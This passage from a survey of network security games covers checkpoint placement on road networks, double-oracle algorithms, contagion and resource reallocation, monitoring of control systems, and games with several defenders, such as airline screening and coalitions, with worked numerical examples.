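Tsai and colleagues' approximation ignores the last term and estimates the chance of interception as the sum of the probabilities along the route. A linear program can then find the street probabilities without listing any routes. It has an unknown *x* for each street, the probability of a checkpoint there, and an unknown *d* for each junction, the estimated chance of catching the attacker before that junction. It minimises the largest expected loss at any target under these conditions:

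1. At every entry point, *d* is 0.
2. For every street from *u* to *v*, *d*(*v*) is at most *d*(*u*) plus the street's *x*.
3. The values of *x* lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most the number of checkpoints.

The second condition makes *d* at each junction no larger than the total along the least protected route to it. The program is exact if the police have only one checkpoint, because then no route can cross more than one.

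Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) proved in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* that with more checkpoints, the error has no upper limit. In their example, three parallel roads lead from the entry point to a first target worth 1, and a single road continues to a second, more valuable target. The police have two checkpoints.

If the second target is worth 2, the program checks each of the three parallel roads 60% of the time and the last road 20% of the time. It estimates that the police catch 60% of attackers heading for the first target and 80% of those heading for the second, for an expected loss of 0.4 either way. But the police catch only 73% of attackers heading for the second target, because whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other is on one of the three parallel roads, and some routes cross both.

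| Value of second target | Loss the program predicts | Actual loss under its plan | Loss under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 16.9 | 0.66 |

Jain and colleagues put the actual loss in the first row at 0.8 or more, but their own general formula gives 0.53. In the second row, the police catch 83% of attackers heading for the valuable target instead of the 99.5% the program predicted, which makes the loss 34 times as large. The best plan keeps a checkpoint on the last road almost all the time.

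Jain and colleagues also tested the approximation on maps of southern Mumbai with three targets and two checkpoints. It gave a suboptimal plan in at least 90% of trials. The average extra loss was 215 on the smaller map and 250 on the larger one, where targets were worth 500 on average.

#### When the sum can be made correct

The failure in this example comes from the daily limit on checkpoints. Suppose the police can use any number each day, as long as they average two. They could check all three parallel roads on 60% of days, only the last road on 20%, and none on the rest. No route crosses two checkpoints on the same day, so the police catch exactly 60% and 80% of attackers, as the program predicted. The loss is 0.4, lower than any plan with two checkpoints every day can achieve.

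Matuschke (2022), in *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, shows how far this idea extends. His defender pays for each inspection but has no daily limit on them. Each route has a required chance of interception, so the inspection probabilities along it must add up to at least that much. He asks when this condition is also sufficient for some mixture of rosters to meet every requirement at once.

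On a road network, it is enough for the requirement to be a fixed number minus a set amount for each street used. Suppose a smuggler earns 10 from a delivery, pays 1 for each street, and loses 20 if caught. A route of three streets is worth using unless the chance of interception is at least (10 − 3)/20, or 35%. For a route of four streets, the threshold is 30%. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the mixture of rosters. The requirements in the example with two targets also have this form if each target's amount is assigned to an imaginary last street.

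Matuschke proved that deciding whether a suitable mixture exists is NP-complete for arbitrary collections of routes and requirements. Drawing each checkpoint independently always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the required interception. This guarantee protects a very valuable target poorly, because the loss depends on how many attackers get through.

### The double-oracle method

Jain and colleagues' algorithm, RUGGED, finds the exact optimum for a fixed number of checkpoints. It uses the *double-oracle* method, which McMahan and colleagues developed for zero-sum games with too many strategies to list. An oracle here is a procedure that finds one player's best response.

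1. Start with a few rosters and a few routes.
2. Solve the small game in which the players can use only these. This is a linear program, and it gives a mixed strategy for each player.
3. Search all possible rosters for the defender's best response to the attacker's current mixture, and add it.
4. Search all possible routes for the attacker's best response to the defender's current mixture, and add it.
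5. Return to step 2, unless neither search found an improvement.

When the algorithm stops, each player's strategy is a best response among all strategies in the full game, so the pair is an equilibrium. The algorithm must stop because the numbers of rosters and routes are finite. It takes three rounds in a game with a single checkpoint and two roads, A and B, to a target worth 10.

| Round | Rosters in the small game | Routes in the small game | Expected loss | Added next |
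|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | route B |
| 2 | A | A, B | 10 | roster B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 5 | nothing |

The searches also show how close the current plan is to the best one. The defender's largest possible loss under the current plan is what the attacker gains by taking the best route against it. The attacker's current mixture is sure to gain at least what it would against the defender's best roster. The defender's loss under the best plan lies between these two amounts. On one network with 50 nodes, the gap between them fell to 1% of the maximum target value after about 210 rounds, while the exact solution took 310.

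#### Two hard searches

Both searches are NP-hard, even with one entry point and one target. The defender has to choose the streets that block the most valuable collection of routes, which is a coverage problem like the one for cameras.

The attacker's search resembles finding a shortest path, except that the risk a street adds depends on the rest of the route. If the police always check two streets on the same days, using both is no riskier than using one. The proof relates this search to a logic puzzle in which each variable must be true or false and each clause can be satisfied in any of three ways. Every street has a label such as "*x* is true" or "*x* is false". The defender picks one label at random and blocks every street with that label. The attacker must choose one street for each variable and one for each clause.

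Every route uses at least one of the two labels for each variable, so the police catch the attacker at least half the time. The chance of catching the attacker is exactly half only if the route never uses both labels for the same variable, and such a route gives a solution to the puzzle.

RUGGED solves both searches with mixed-integer programs. The running times on maps of southern Mumbai grow quickly with the number of checkpoints.

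| Junctions | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.9 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 129 | 6.6 seconds | 33 seconds | 52 minutes |
| 252 | 17 seconds | 10 minutes | 9.5 hours |

*Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) extended the method to all of Mumbai, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. Its algorithm, SNARES, begins with rosters drawn from the minimum cut around the most valuable target. It then tries a quick search for any improvement, which for the defender means repeatedly picking the street that blocks the most valuable remaining routes. It runs the exact search only when the quick one finds no improvement, so the final plan is still optimal.

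Scale remained a problem. Iwashita and colleagues report that solving such a game can take days or more when the inputs change, and that even moving the entry points or targets can greatly affect the running time. To simplify the map, they restrict checkpoints to a short list of streets and merge the junctions at either end of each remaining street. The resulting plan gives the same protection on the full map as on the simplified one, but a better plan may use streets not on the list.

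### Contagion that meets resistance

An attack can also spread to many targets at once, as a virus does. If protected targets can resist it, the damage depends on how the defender has protected the rest of the network.

#### Two sides competing for support

In counterinsurgency, a government that cannot reach the whole population may try to win over local leaders who influence others. *Security Games for Controlling Contagion* (Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe, 2012) models this as a zero-sum game on a network of leaders. Each side chooses a few leaders from whom its support begins to spread. The insurgents try to spread their influence as widely as possible, and the government tries to limit it.

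Suppose three leaders, A, B and C, are connected in a row, and support crosses each link with probability 0.5. If the insurgents start with A and the government does nothing, they win 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 leaders on average. If the government has already won B, and leaders never change sides, the insurgents win only A. The payoff from approaching A therefore depends on what the government does at B.

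Both sides have a very large number of possible starting groups, so Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe use the double-oracle method with approximate searches. This makes larger networks manageable but doesn't guarantee an exact equilibrium. Simple search rules did as well as sophisticated ones in networks with tightly connected clusters, but worse where leaders had fewer connections.

The model assumes that both sides know who influences whom. *Bayesian security games for controlling contagion* (Tsai, Qian and colleagues, 2013) drops this assumption because one side often knows much more than the other about a social network.

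#### Moving resources after the attack

In Li and colleagues' model, a well-protected target can stop an attack from spreading, and neighbours' resources count towards its protection without being moved. Their approximation rounds the solution of a linear program and needs twice the resources. They also proved that the program's answer can be off by a factor of 2, so rounding it differently could not give a better guarantee.

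Counting the same resource in two places is reasonable for a camera that watches two rooms. It is less reasonable for doctors during an epidemic, because a doctor who leaves one city to help another is no longer available at home. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation*, therefore require the defender to move resources. Their game has four steps:

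1. The defender divides a fixed amount of resources among the targets.
2. The attacker, who sees this allocation, strikes one target.
3. The defender moves resources between neighbouring targets. Each link has a limit on the share of a target's resources that can cross it.
4. The attack reaches every target within a fixed number of links. Each one that has less than it needs suffers damage equal to its value.

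Protection in this model prevents damage at a target but does not stop the attack from passing through it. Target independence still fails, because the loss from an attack on one city depends on how many doctors its neighbours have.

Suppose four cities lie in a row, each needs 2 units of resources for protection, and an attack on one city also reaches its immediate neighbours. If cities can't share resources, full protection takes 8 units. If resources can move freely between neighbours, 6 units are enough, placed 1, 2, 2 and 1 along the row. When the attacker strikes the second city, the fourth sends one unit to the third, which sends one to the second, which sends one to the first. All three affected cities then have 2. If the same units could count for two neighbouring cities at once, 4 units would be enough, with 2 in each of the middle cities.

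The difference is largest in a star network. If an attack on the hub reaches 99 outer cities and each city needs one unit, a single shared unit at the hub would protect all 100 cities, whereas the defender needs 100 units if resources have to move.

#### Which cities to save

Bai and colleagues proved that two parts of this problem are each NP-hard on their own. One is moving resources after an attack when there are too few to save every affected city. The other is choosing the original allocation, which is hard even if nothing can move and all targets need the same amount of resources.

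The second proof uses the vertex cover problem. Each original target in a network is worth 1, and a worthless target is added in the middle of every link. An attack on a middle target reaches both ends of the link, so the defender loses 2 unless at least one end is protected. Keeping the worst loss to 1 therefore means protecting at least one end of every link. If the defender cannot protect everything, the worst loss is either 1 or 2, so even guaranteeing a loss less than twice the minimum is NP-hard.

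Deciding whether the defender can prevent all damage is much easier. The defender then has to save every affected target, so there is no need to choose which ones to save, and a linear program can find the amounts.

When some damage is unavoidable, Bai and colleagues' approximation has at most twice the loss of the best plan that uses half the resources. They also showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain problems are to approximate, is true, no polynomial-time method can bring both the loss factor and the resource factor below 2.

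In the experiments, attacks reached every target within two links. The losses in the table are for a defender with half the resources needed to protect all the targets. The greedy rule protects the most valuable targets first and never moves resources between targets.

| Network | Targets | Resources for full protection, without and with movement | Worst loss, greedy rule | Worst loss, approximation | Worst loss, best plan |
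|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 1,037 and 587 | 278 | 107 | 69 |
| US air routes | 221 | 341 and 340 | 179 | 204 | 170 |
| Facebook | 600 | 600 and 524 | 188 | 58 | 51 |
| Twitter | 1,000 | 1,000 and 623 | 302 | 55 | 53 |

Moving resources hardly helped on the air network, probably in part because the experiment limited movement on each route according to its number of flights relative to the busiest route, so most cities could send little. City populations also varied greatly, so protecting the largest cities first worked well. On the Facebook network, the exact method took more than five hours and the approximation took about 42 minutes.

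### Attacks that continue over time

In the models so far, the game ends after one attack. A *linear influence network* describes a longer game in which the loss of one asset changes the value and exposure of the others. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* studies an example with three assets worth 10, 10 and 20 on their own.

One table of weights spreads each asset's own worth over the network. For example, 70% of the second asset's worth stays with it, 20% goes to the first asset and 10% to the third. Another table gives the support each asset receives, and this support makes the asset harder to compromise. An attack on an undefended asset succeeds with probability 0.7 if the asset has no support and 0.4 if it has full support. If the defender is protecting the asset, these probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.2.

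| Asset | Own worth | Worth in the network | Support | Chance of success, undefended | Chance of success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 0.8 | 46% | 26% |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 0.9 | 43% | 23% |

Attacking asset 3 gives the attacker an expected immediate gain of 0.23 × 22 = 5.1 even when that asset is defended, which is more than the attacker can expect from either of the other assets when undefended. But the attacker also has to consider later rounds. Once asset 2 is compromised, asset 1 is worth only 9 in the network. If asset 1 also loses the support it received from asset 2, the chance of compromising it when it is undefended rises from 40% to 46%.

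Each of the three assets is either compromised or not, so the network has eight possible states. In every round, each player chooses one asset to attack or defend, or does nothing. In a given state, the result of an attack depends only on which asset is attacked and whether the defender is protecting it. Target independence therefore holds in each round, as long as the payoffs include the value of the next state. The dependence between assets is now represented by the states, whose number doubles with each additional asset and reaches about a million with twenty assets.

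The defender in these experiments uses Q-learning instead of committing to a plan. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and the defender chooses actions with higher estimates more often. The attacker knows this method and can track the estimates, so it can predict how likely the defender is to choose each action and influence what the defender learns.

Over 50 trials of 2,000 games each, this attacker earned significantly more than the defender. It also did better than an attacker who knew the defender's estimates but always took the best immediate gain. An attacker with a larger neural network for predicting future gains exploited the defender more successfully. When the defender acted more randomly, the informed attacker earned more, but its advantage over an ordinary learning attacker shrank. These results show the danger of learning in front of an informed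 opponent, but they do not measure how well a defender could do by committing to a good plan from the start.

#### Monitoring a control system

In power grids and other control systems, a disturbance at one point affects the whole network. Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira (2026), in *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, study a system in which every node continually adjusts to its neighbours. The defender first chooses which nodes to monitor. The attacker then feeds false signals into one or two nodes, trying to cause the greatest total disturbance without setting off an alarm at a monitored node.

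Because the false signals spread, a monitor can limit attacks that begin elsewhere. The damage from an attack therefore depends on where the monitors are, even when the attacked node has none, so target independence fails. Finding the best location exactly means considering every group of nodes the attacker might choose. A network of 20 nodes has 190 possible pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the exact method with simple measures of a node's importance, using random networks of 10 to 20 nodes and a single monitor. The best single measure was *betweenness*, which counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between others. In three-quarters of the smaller networks, with up to 14 nodes, choosing the monitor this way increased the worst disturbance by less than 10% compared with the exact method. It cut computing time by about 90%. The gaps grew in larger networks, especially for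 measures based on a node's number of links or its average distance from the others.

On a standard model of a power grid with 14 connection points, the simple measures chose point 4, while the best choice was point 2. The worst disturbance differed by less than 2% between the two. Point 8, which is much less central, was only about 10% worse than the best, so this test had little room for large mistakes.

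### What each model gives up

| Model | What can be computed | What the model gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Routes, using street probabilities | an approximate plan in polynomial time | exactness with several checkpoints |
| Routes, using the double-oracle method | the exact plan, sometimes for a whole city | predictable running times |
| Competition for support | approximate plans | a guarantee of the best plan |
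| Shared resources | a plan with a guarantee if resources are doubled | randomised defence |
| Moving resources | exact plans for up to 1,000 targets in tests | randomised defence |
| Linear influence network | strategies for three assets | commitment by the defender, scale |
| Monitored control system | exact plans for up to 20 nodes | randomised defence, scale |

All of these models except the linear influence network also assume that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The double-oracle method depends on this assumption because it stops at a Nash equilibrium, which in other games may not give the defender the best plan to commit to.

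A defender loses less by not randomising when the attacker can see the defender's choices anyway. Bai and colleagues consider only fixed allocations because the locations of medical resources are usually public.

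## When connected targets have different defenders

A defender who owns every target bears the whole loss from an attack and can weigh it against the cost of protection. When targets have different owners, each owner considers only its own losses, so protection can be too weak or too strong even if target independence holds.

### Airlines that screen only their own bags

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. According to *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002), the bag containing the bomb had been checked in at Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still at risk from bags that other airlines have accepted.

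Their model has two identical airlines, each deciding whether to screen the bags its own passengers check in. Neither has time to screen transferred bags. The model uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that an airline without screening loads a bomb that explodes on its own plane.
- *q* is the probability that it accepts a bomb that explodes on the other airline's plane after a transfer.
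- *L* is the loss from an explosion.
- *c* is the cost of screening.

The table shows each airline's expected cost, with airline 1 first. The figures in brackets are for Kunreuther and Heal's example, in which *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 185.

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 screens | *c*, *c* (185, 185) | *c* + *qL*, *pL* (285, 200) |
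| Airline 1 does not screen | *pL*, *c* + *qL* (200, 285) | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* each (280, 280) |

If airline 2 screens, airline 1 can pay 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200, so it screens too. If airline 2 does not screen, screening lowers airline 1's expected loss from 280 to 100. That saves 180, which is less than the 185 screening costs, so airline 1 does not screen. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does, and the second costs each airline 95 more.

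Screening saves less in the second case because Kunreuther and Heal assume that two explosions do no more harm than one. If a transferred bag would have caused the loss anyway, an airline gains nothing by stopping a bomb among its own bags. If the losses added up, screening would always save 200, and each airline would screen regardless of what the other did.

| Cost of screening | What separate airlines do | What would be best for the two together |
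|---|---|---|
| below 180 | both screen | both screen |
| 180 to 200 | both screen or neither does | both screen |
| 200 to 280 | neither screens | both screen |
| above 280 | neither screens | neither screens |

When screening costs between 200 and 280, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma, and persuading one to screen does nothing to persuade the other. When it costs between 180 and 200, persuading one helps persuade the other. At a price of 185, a fine of just over 5 for not screening would be enough to make both airlines screen. Airlines that screen could also refuse bags from those that do not. Making airlines liable for damage to others would work in theory, but it requires tracing the damage to its source, and investigators took many months to trace the Lockerbie bomb to a particular bag.

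The number of owners matters more when one failure can spread to everyone. A bomb can explode on only one plane, while a virus on one computer can infect the whole network. The next table shows how much an owner saves by investing when no other owner has, using the same values of *p*, *q* and *L* in both cases.

| Number of owners | Airline's saving | Computer owner's saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
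| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 50 | 181 | 1 |

This model has no strategic attacker. The probabilities *p* and *q* are fixed, so the danger to one airline does not grow when the other starts screening. This assumption is reasonable for accidental fires in a block of flats, another of Kunreuther and Heal's examples, but a bomber can check in with whichever airline does not screen.

### Adding an attacker

In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) added an attacker who chooses which site to strike, at the same time as the sites' owners decide whether to invest in protection. The attacker can strike at most one site, and the attack may spread from there to a neighbour.

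If investing protects a site only against direct attacks, as with the airlines, target independence holds because the damage from an attack depends only on whether the attacked site has invested. An owner also no longer needs to know whether the neighbours have invested. With a single attack, a site cannot suffer both a direct loss and a transferred one, so investing always saves the full expected loss from a direct attack.

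For example, suppose a direct attack costs either of two sites an expected 500 if it has not invested, and investing costs 100. An attack on site A also does an expected 300 of damage at site B unless A has invested. Attacks on B do not spread. Launching an attack costs the attacker 100. In equilibrium:

- The attacker strikes each site with probability 0.2 and otherwise does nothing. Investing then saves an owner 0.2 × 500 = 100, exactly what it costs.
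- A invests with probability 0.875 and B with probability 0.8. The attacker's expected gain is 0.125 × 800 = 100 at A and 0.2 × 500 = 100 at B, exactly the cost of an attack.

A's owner invests more often than B's, although A's owner bears none of the damage at B. Chan and colleagues call this an implicit form of cooperation. It arises because the attacker would always prefer A if A's owner did not invest more often.

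They proved that these games have no equilibrium in which every player acts predictably, and gave an algorithm that finds all the equilibria in little more time than it takes to sort the sites. For games in which investing also blocks most transferred attacks, they used a learning heuristic on a map of the internet with 27,106 networks and 100,402 links. In one such game, investing cost about 0.1% of the loss from a successful attack, yet nobody invested in equilibrium. The attacker chose among so many targets that even the roughly 1,000 most likely ones each had about a one in a thousand chance of being attacked. In games with random costs and losses, many owners did invest at least some of the time.

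### Two effects on the neighbours

When the attacker moves second, as in a Stackelberg game, one owner's protection can reduce the damage that spreads to other owners, but it can also lead the attacker to target them instead.

The first effect appears in the star network from Letchford and Vorobeychik's proof, where a failure at the hub brings down all 100 targets. A single owner pays 1.98 to cover the hub 99% of the time and loses 2.98 in total, including that payment. If every target has its own owner, the hub's effective value is still 100, but its owner has only 1 of that to lose and will not pay 1.98 to make the attacker choose another target. The hub stays unprotected, and the owners together lose 100.

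The second effect can occur even when the targets are not linked. Suppose two owners each have a warehouse worth 10, and a successful attack harms only the warehouse it hits. Covering a warehouse all the time costs 6, and partial coverage costs proportionally less. The attacker strikes the less protected warehouse, or picks one at random if they are equally protected.

1. With no protection, each owner loses 5 on average.
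2. The first owner pays 0.06 for 1% coverage. The attacker now always strikes the second warehouse, whose owner expects to lose 10.
3. The second owner buys 2% coverage, which sends the attacker back to the first.
4. The owners keep outbidding each other until both warehouses have full coverage.

Each owner pays 6 for protection, so together they pay 12 to avoid a loss of 10. Neither gains by stopping, because an owner who stopped would save 6 and lose 10.

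In an earlier draft of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal describe the same effect with burglar alarms. If a burglar picks one of *n* identical houses at random, each has a 1/*n* chance of a break-in. When one household puts up a sign advertising its alarm, the chance for each of the others rises to 1/(*n* − 1). A hidden alarm does not have this effect, and may even protect the neighbours by making burglary riskier throughout the area.

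### Over-protection of unconnected targets

Lou and colleagues analysed this bidding contest for any number of owners. If each of *n* owners has one target worth *v*, and full coverage costs *c*, an equilibrium exists only if *v* is at least *c*. In that equilibrium, every owner buys full coverage.

The *price of anarchy* measures this waste. Here it is the owners' total cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a single planner could achieve. With one attack, a planner can limit the total to *v* by protecting nothing, so the price of anarchy is *nc*/*v* whenever *nc* exceeds *v*. If each warehouse is worth 10 and costs 6 to protect, the price of anarchy is 1.2 with two owners, 6 with ten and 60 with a hundred.

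No equilibrium exists if coverage costs more than the target is worth. Suppose each owner has a warehouse worth *v* = 10 that costs *c* = 20 to cover fully. At full coverage, an owner would rather lose 10 than pay 20. At any lower common level, an owner would gain by adding a little coverage and sending the attacker to someone else. The owners come closest to an equilibrium when each chooses coverage of *v*/*c*, or 50%. With two owners, neither could then gain more than 2.5 by changing its coverage.

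Equilibria are rarer still when each owner has several targets. An owner with *k* targets pays *kc* to cover them all, but a single attack can destroy only one, so full coverage is stable only if *v* is at least *kc*. If each owner had two of the warehouses worth 10, full coverage would cost 12 and the game would have no equilibrium. The closest approximation to an equilibrium would be 83% coverage of every warehouse.

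In a more general version of the model, a target can also have a cost or benefit for its owner when nobody attacks it. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* (Lou and Vorobeychik, 2015) also reports that the price of anarchy then usually approaches a constant as the number of owners grows. In one example, a target costs its owner 1 if nobody attacks it. If the attacker strikes it, it costs 2 when covered and 10 when uncovered. Covering a target costs 1. With 100 owners of one target each, the total cost is 201 in equilibrium and 109 under the best plan, a ratio of 1.84. The ratio approaches 2 as more owners join.

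The waste still grows by 1 with each new owner, as it would in the simpler model, and is 92 with 100 owners. The ratio levels off because each additional target also adds 1 to the cost of the best plan.

### When failures also spread

The two effects can partly cancel each other. Suppose a fire in either warehouse spreads to the other with probability *s*, whether or not the other is protected. As long as *s* is below 1, each owner still prefers the attack to fall on the other warehouse, so the bidding still ends with full coverage at a total cost of 12. Without protection, the expected loss from an attack is now 10 + 10*s*, so full coverage is wasteful if *s* is below 20% and the best plan if *s* is above 20%.

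Lou and colleagues studied larger networks by computer. They used the cascade model and spread assumption from Letchford and Vorobeychik, but calculated a separate effective value for each defender, counting only the losses that matter to that defender.

#### Finding a defender's best response

Their mixed-integer program finds one defender's best plan when the other defenders' plans are fixed. ERASER marks a single attacked target, but this program marks every target in the attack set, because Lou and colleagues assume that the attacker picks one of them at random. Its constraints set a target's marker to 1 exactly when no other target offers the attacker more. The program then maximises the defender's average payoff over the marked targets, minus the cost of protection. Averaging requires dividing by the number of marked targets, which is not a linear operation, so they replace it with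 equivalent linear constraints. They also treat targets as tied when their payoffs differ by a tiny amount, since rounding errors would otherwise break ties.

One way to approximate an equilibrium is to let the defenders take turns switching to their best responses, repeat this from many random starting points, and keep the set of plans from which no defender could gain much by switching. In tests with two defenders and 10 targets, and with five defenders and 20 targets, this came closer to an equilibrium than random search or simulated annealing.

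#### How the number of owners matters

Lou and colleagues generated square grids, Erdős–Rényi networks and preferential attachment networks, each with 64 targets. They divided the targets among 1 to 64 owners and ran 40 samples for each setting. For the Erdős–Rényi and preferential attachment networks, they used software that keeps closely linked targets under the same owner.

| Chance that a failure crosses a link | A moderate number of owners | One owner per target |
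|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | close to the best result | worst result, from over-protection |
| high | worst result, from under-protection | close to the best result |

On a grid with a 10% chance of spread, the best plan was to protect nothing, but 64 separate owners protected everything. When failures spread easily, the best plan included much more protection, so the same competition between owners did little harm.

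More surprisingly, a moderate number of owners can provide too little protection. With four owners, this happened on a grid when failures crossed links 40% of the time, and on a power network when they did so 70% of the time. An owner with 16 targets has to pay to protect many of them, and gains little by diverting the attacker to a neighbour if the damage is likely to spread back. The most important targets also tended to lie on the borders between owners, where much of the benefit of protecting them went to other owners.

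Three sections of real power networks behaved most like the grids. Over-protection was the main problem even when failures spread fairly easily, but only when there were many owners. With fewer owners, the result was usually close to the best.

Giving each target a different owner can increase the total loss when failures spread easily. In the star network, it raises the loss from 2.98 to 100. The hub's owner would have to buy 99% coverage before the attacker considered any other target. That costs more than the hub is worth to its owner, so the owners never start outbidding each other on coverage.

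### Whose favour does the attacker break ties in?

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. With several defenders, this assumption has no clear meaning, since each may prefer that the attacker choose a different target.

Lou and colleagues give an example with two owners, each with an unprotected target that is worth 1 and costs very little to cover. If each owner assumes that the attacker will break ties in its favour, each expects the attacker to strike the other target. Both conclude that they can leave their targets unprotected and lose nothing, but the attacker will strike one of them. Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford (2014) showed in *Multi-Defender Security Games on Networks* that applying the strong Stackelberg equilibrium in this way can lead to serious under-investment.

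Under Lou and colleagues' alternative, the *average-case Stackelberg equilibrium*, the attacker chooses at random among all the tied targets, so every defender makes the same prediction about the attacker. The bidding between warehouse owners results from this rule, and an exact equilibrium may not exist under it.

*Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) models defenders who each assume the worst. They can guard any target but value the targets differently, as when the US Coast Guard and local police patrol the same port. An exact equilibrium may again not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. But if every defender wants every attack to fail, there are always plans in which no defender can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating, and an efficient algorithm can approximate them.

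#### An attacker whose choices change gradually

*Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) points out that pessimistic defenders can make inconsistent assumptions, since two defenders may each plan for an attack on a different target when only one attack will happen. A tiny error in estimating the attacker's payoffs can also break a tie and greatly change what the defenders get.

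Their attacker chooses targets with probabilities that change smoothly with the payoffs. A target that is clearly worse than the best one has only a small chance of being chosen, and exact ties no longer matter. Suppose no defender can gain more than *ζ* by deviating from a set of plans in the estimated game. If the true game differs from the estimated one by at most *η*, then no defender can gain more than *ζ* + *bη* by deviating in the true game, where *b* is a constant that depends on the game. The guarantee is weakest for a very precise attacker, because small changes in payoffs cause large shifts in the attacker's choice.

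The algorithm for finding such plans builds on the 2018 method. The defenders take turns adding coverage up to a common level, each starting with the target it least wants attacked. Suppose two defenders have one guard each, and three targets are equally attractive to the attacker. Defender 1 least wants A attacked, then B, then C. For defender 2, the order is B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
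| Defender 1's guard | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Defender 2's guard | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Chance that at least one guard is there | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The algorithm then leaves C, the last target it fills, with slightly less coverage than the others, so the attacker almost always attacks C. Defender 1 has no reason to object, because it prefers an attack on C to one on A or B. Defender 2 would prefer an attack on A, but it would have to add coverage at both B and C to cause one, and its guard already spends all its time at those two targets.

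### Defenders who join forces

In this example, the two guards sometimes both stand at B, which wastes one of them. If they planned their rosters together, they could cover every target two-thirds of the time instead of 62%. Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues study this kind of loss in *Defender (Mis)Coordination in Security Games* and cite the Port of Boston as a place where defenders do not fully synchronise their patrols.

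Defenders with different priorities may not want to cooperate, even if cooperating would reduce waste. In *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, Mutzari, Gan and Kraus study which coalitions would last. Members of a coalition pool their guards and act as one defender. An arrangement is in the *core* if no group of defenders can break away and make all its members better off, however the remaining defenders respond.

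They proved that an alliance of all the defenders can always be made stable in this sense, apart from an arbitrarily small possible gain, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a suitable plan. The algorithm again fills the targets in turn, but the guards no longer overlap. Deciding whether any smaller alliances would also be stable is NP-hard, even with two defenders.

This stability depends on the remaining defenders being willing to punish a group that leaves, even if they hurt themselves by doing so. Mutzari, Gan and Kraus acknowledge that this threat may not be credible. The 2022 paper on robust solutions shows that there may be no stable arrangement under a stricter definition, in which the remaining defenders act in their own interest.

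Its example has four defenders with one guard each, and six targets. Defenders 1 and 2 each get 5 or 6 if the attacker strikes one of the last three targets and 0 or 1 if the attacker strikes one of the first three, depending on whether the target is covered. Defenders 3 and 4 have the opposite preferences. Either pair can break away and secure at least 4 for each of its members. But any attack gives one defender from each pair a combined payoff of at most 6 + 1 = 7, so no arrangement can give all four defenders at least 4.

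Mutzari, Gan and Kraus leave links between targets to future work, although cooperation could be especially valuable when targets are linked. In the star network, the 99 outer owners could avoid losing their targets if each contributed 0.02 towards covering the hub. Coalitions in Mutzari, Gan and Kraus's model can share guards in this way, but the defenders cannot pay one another.
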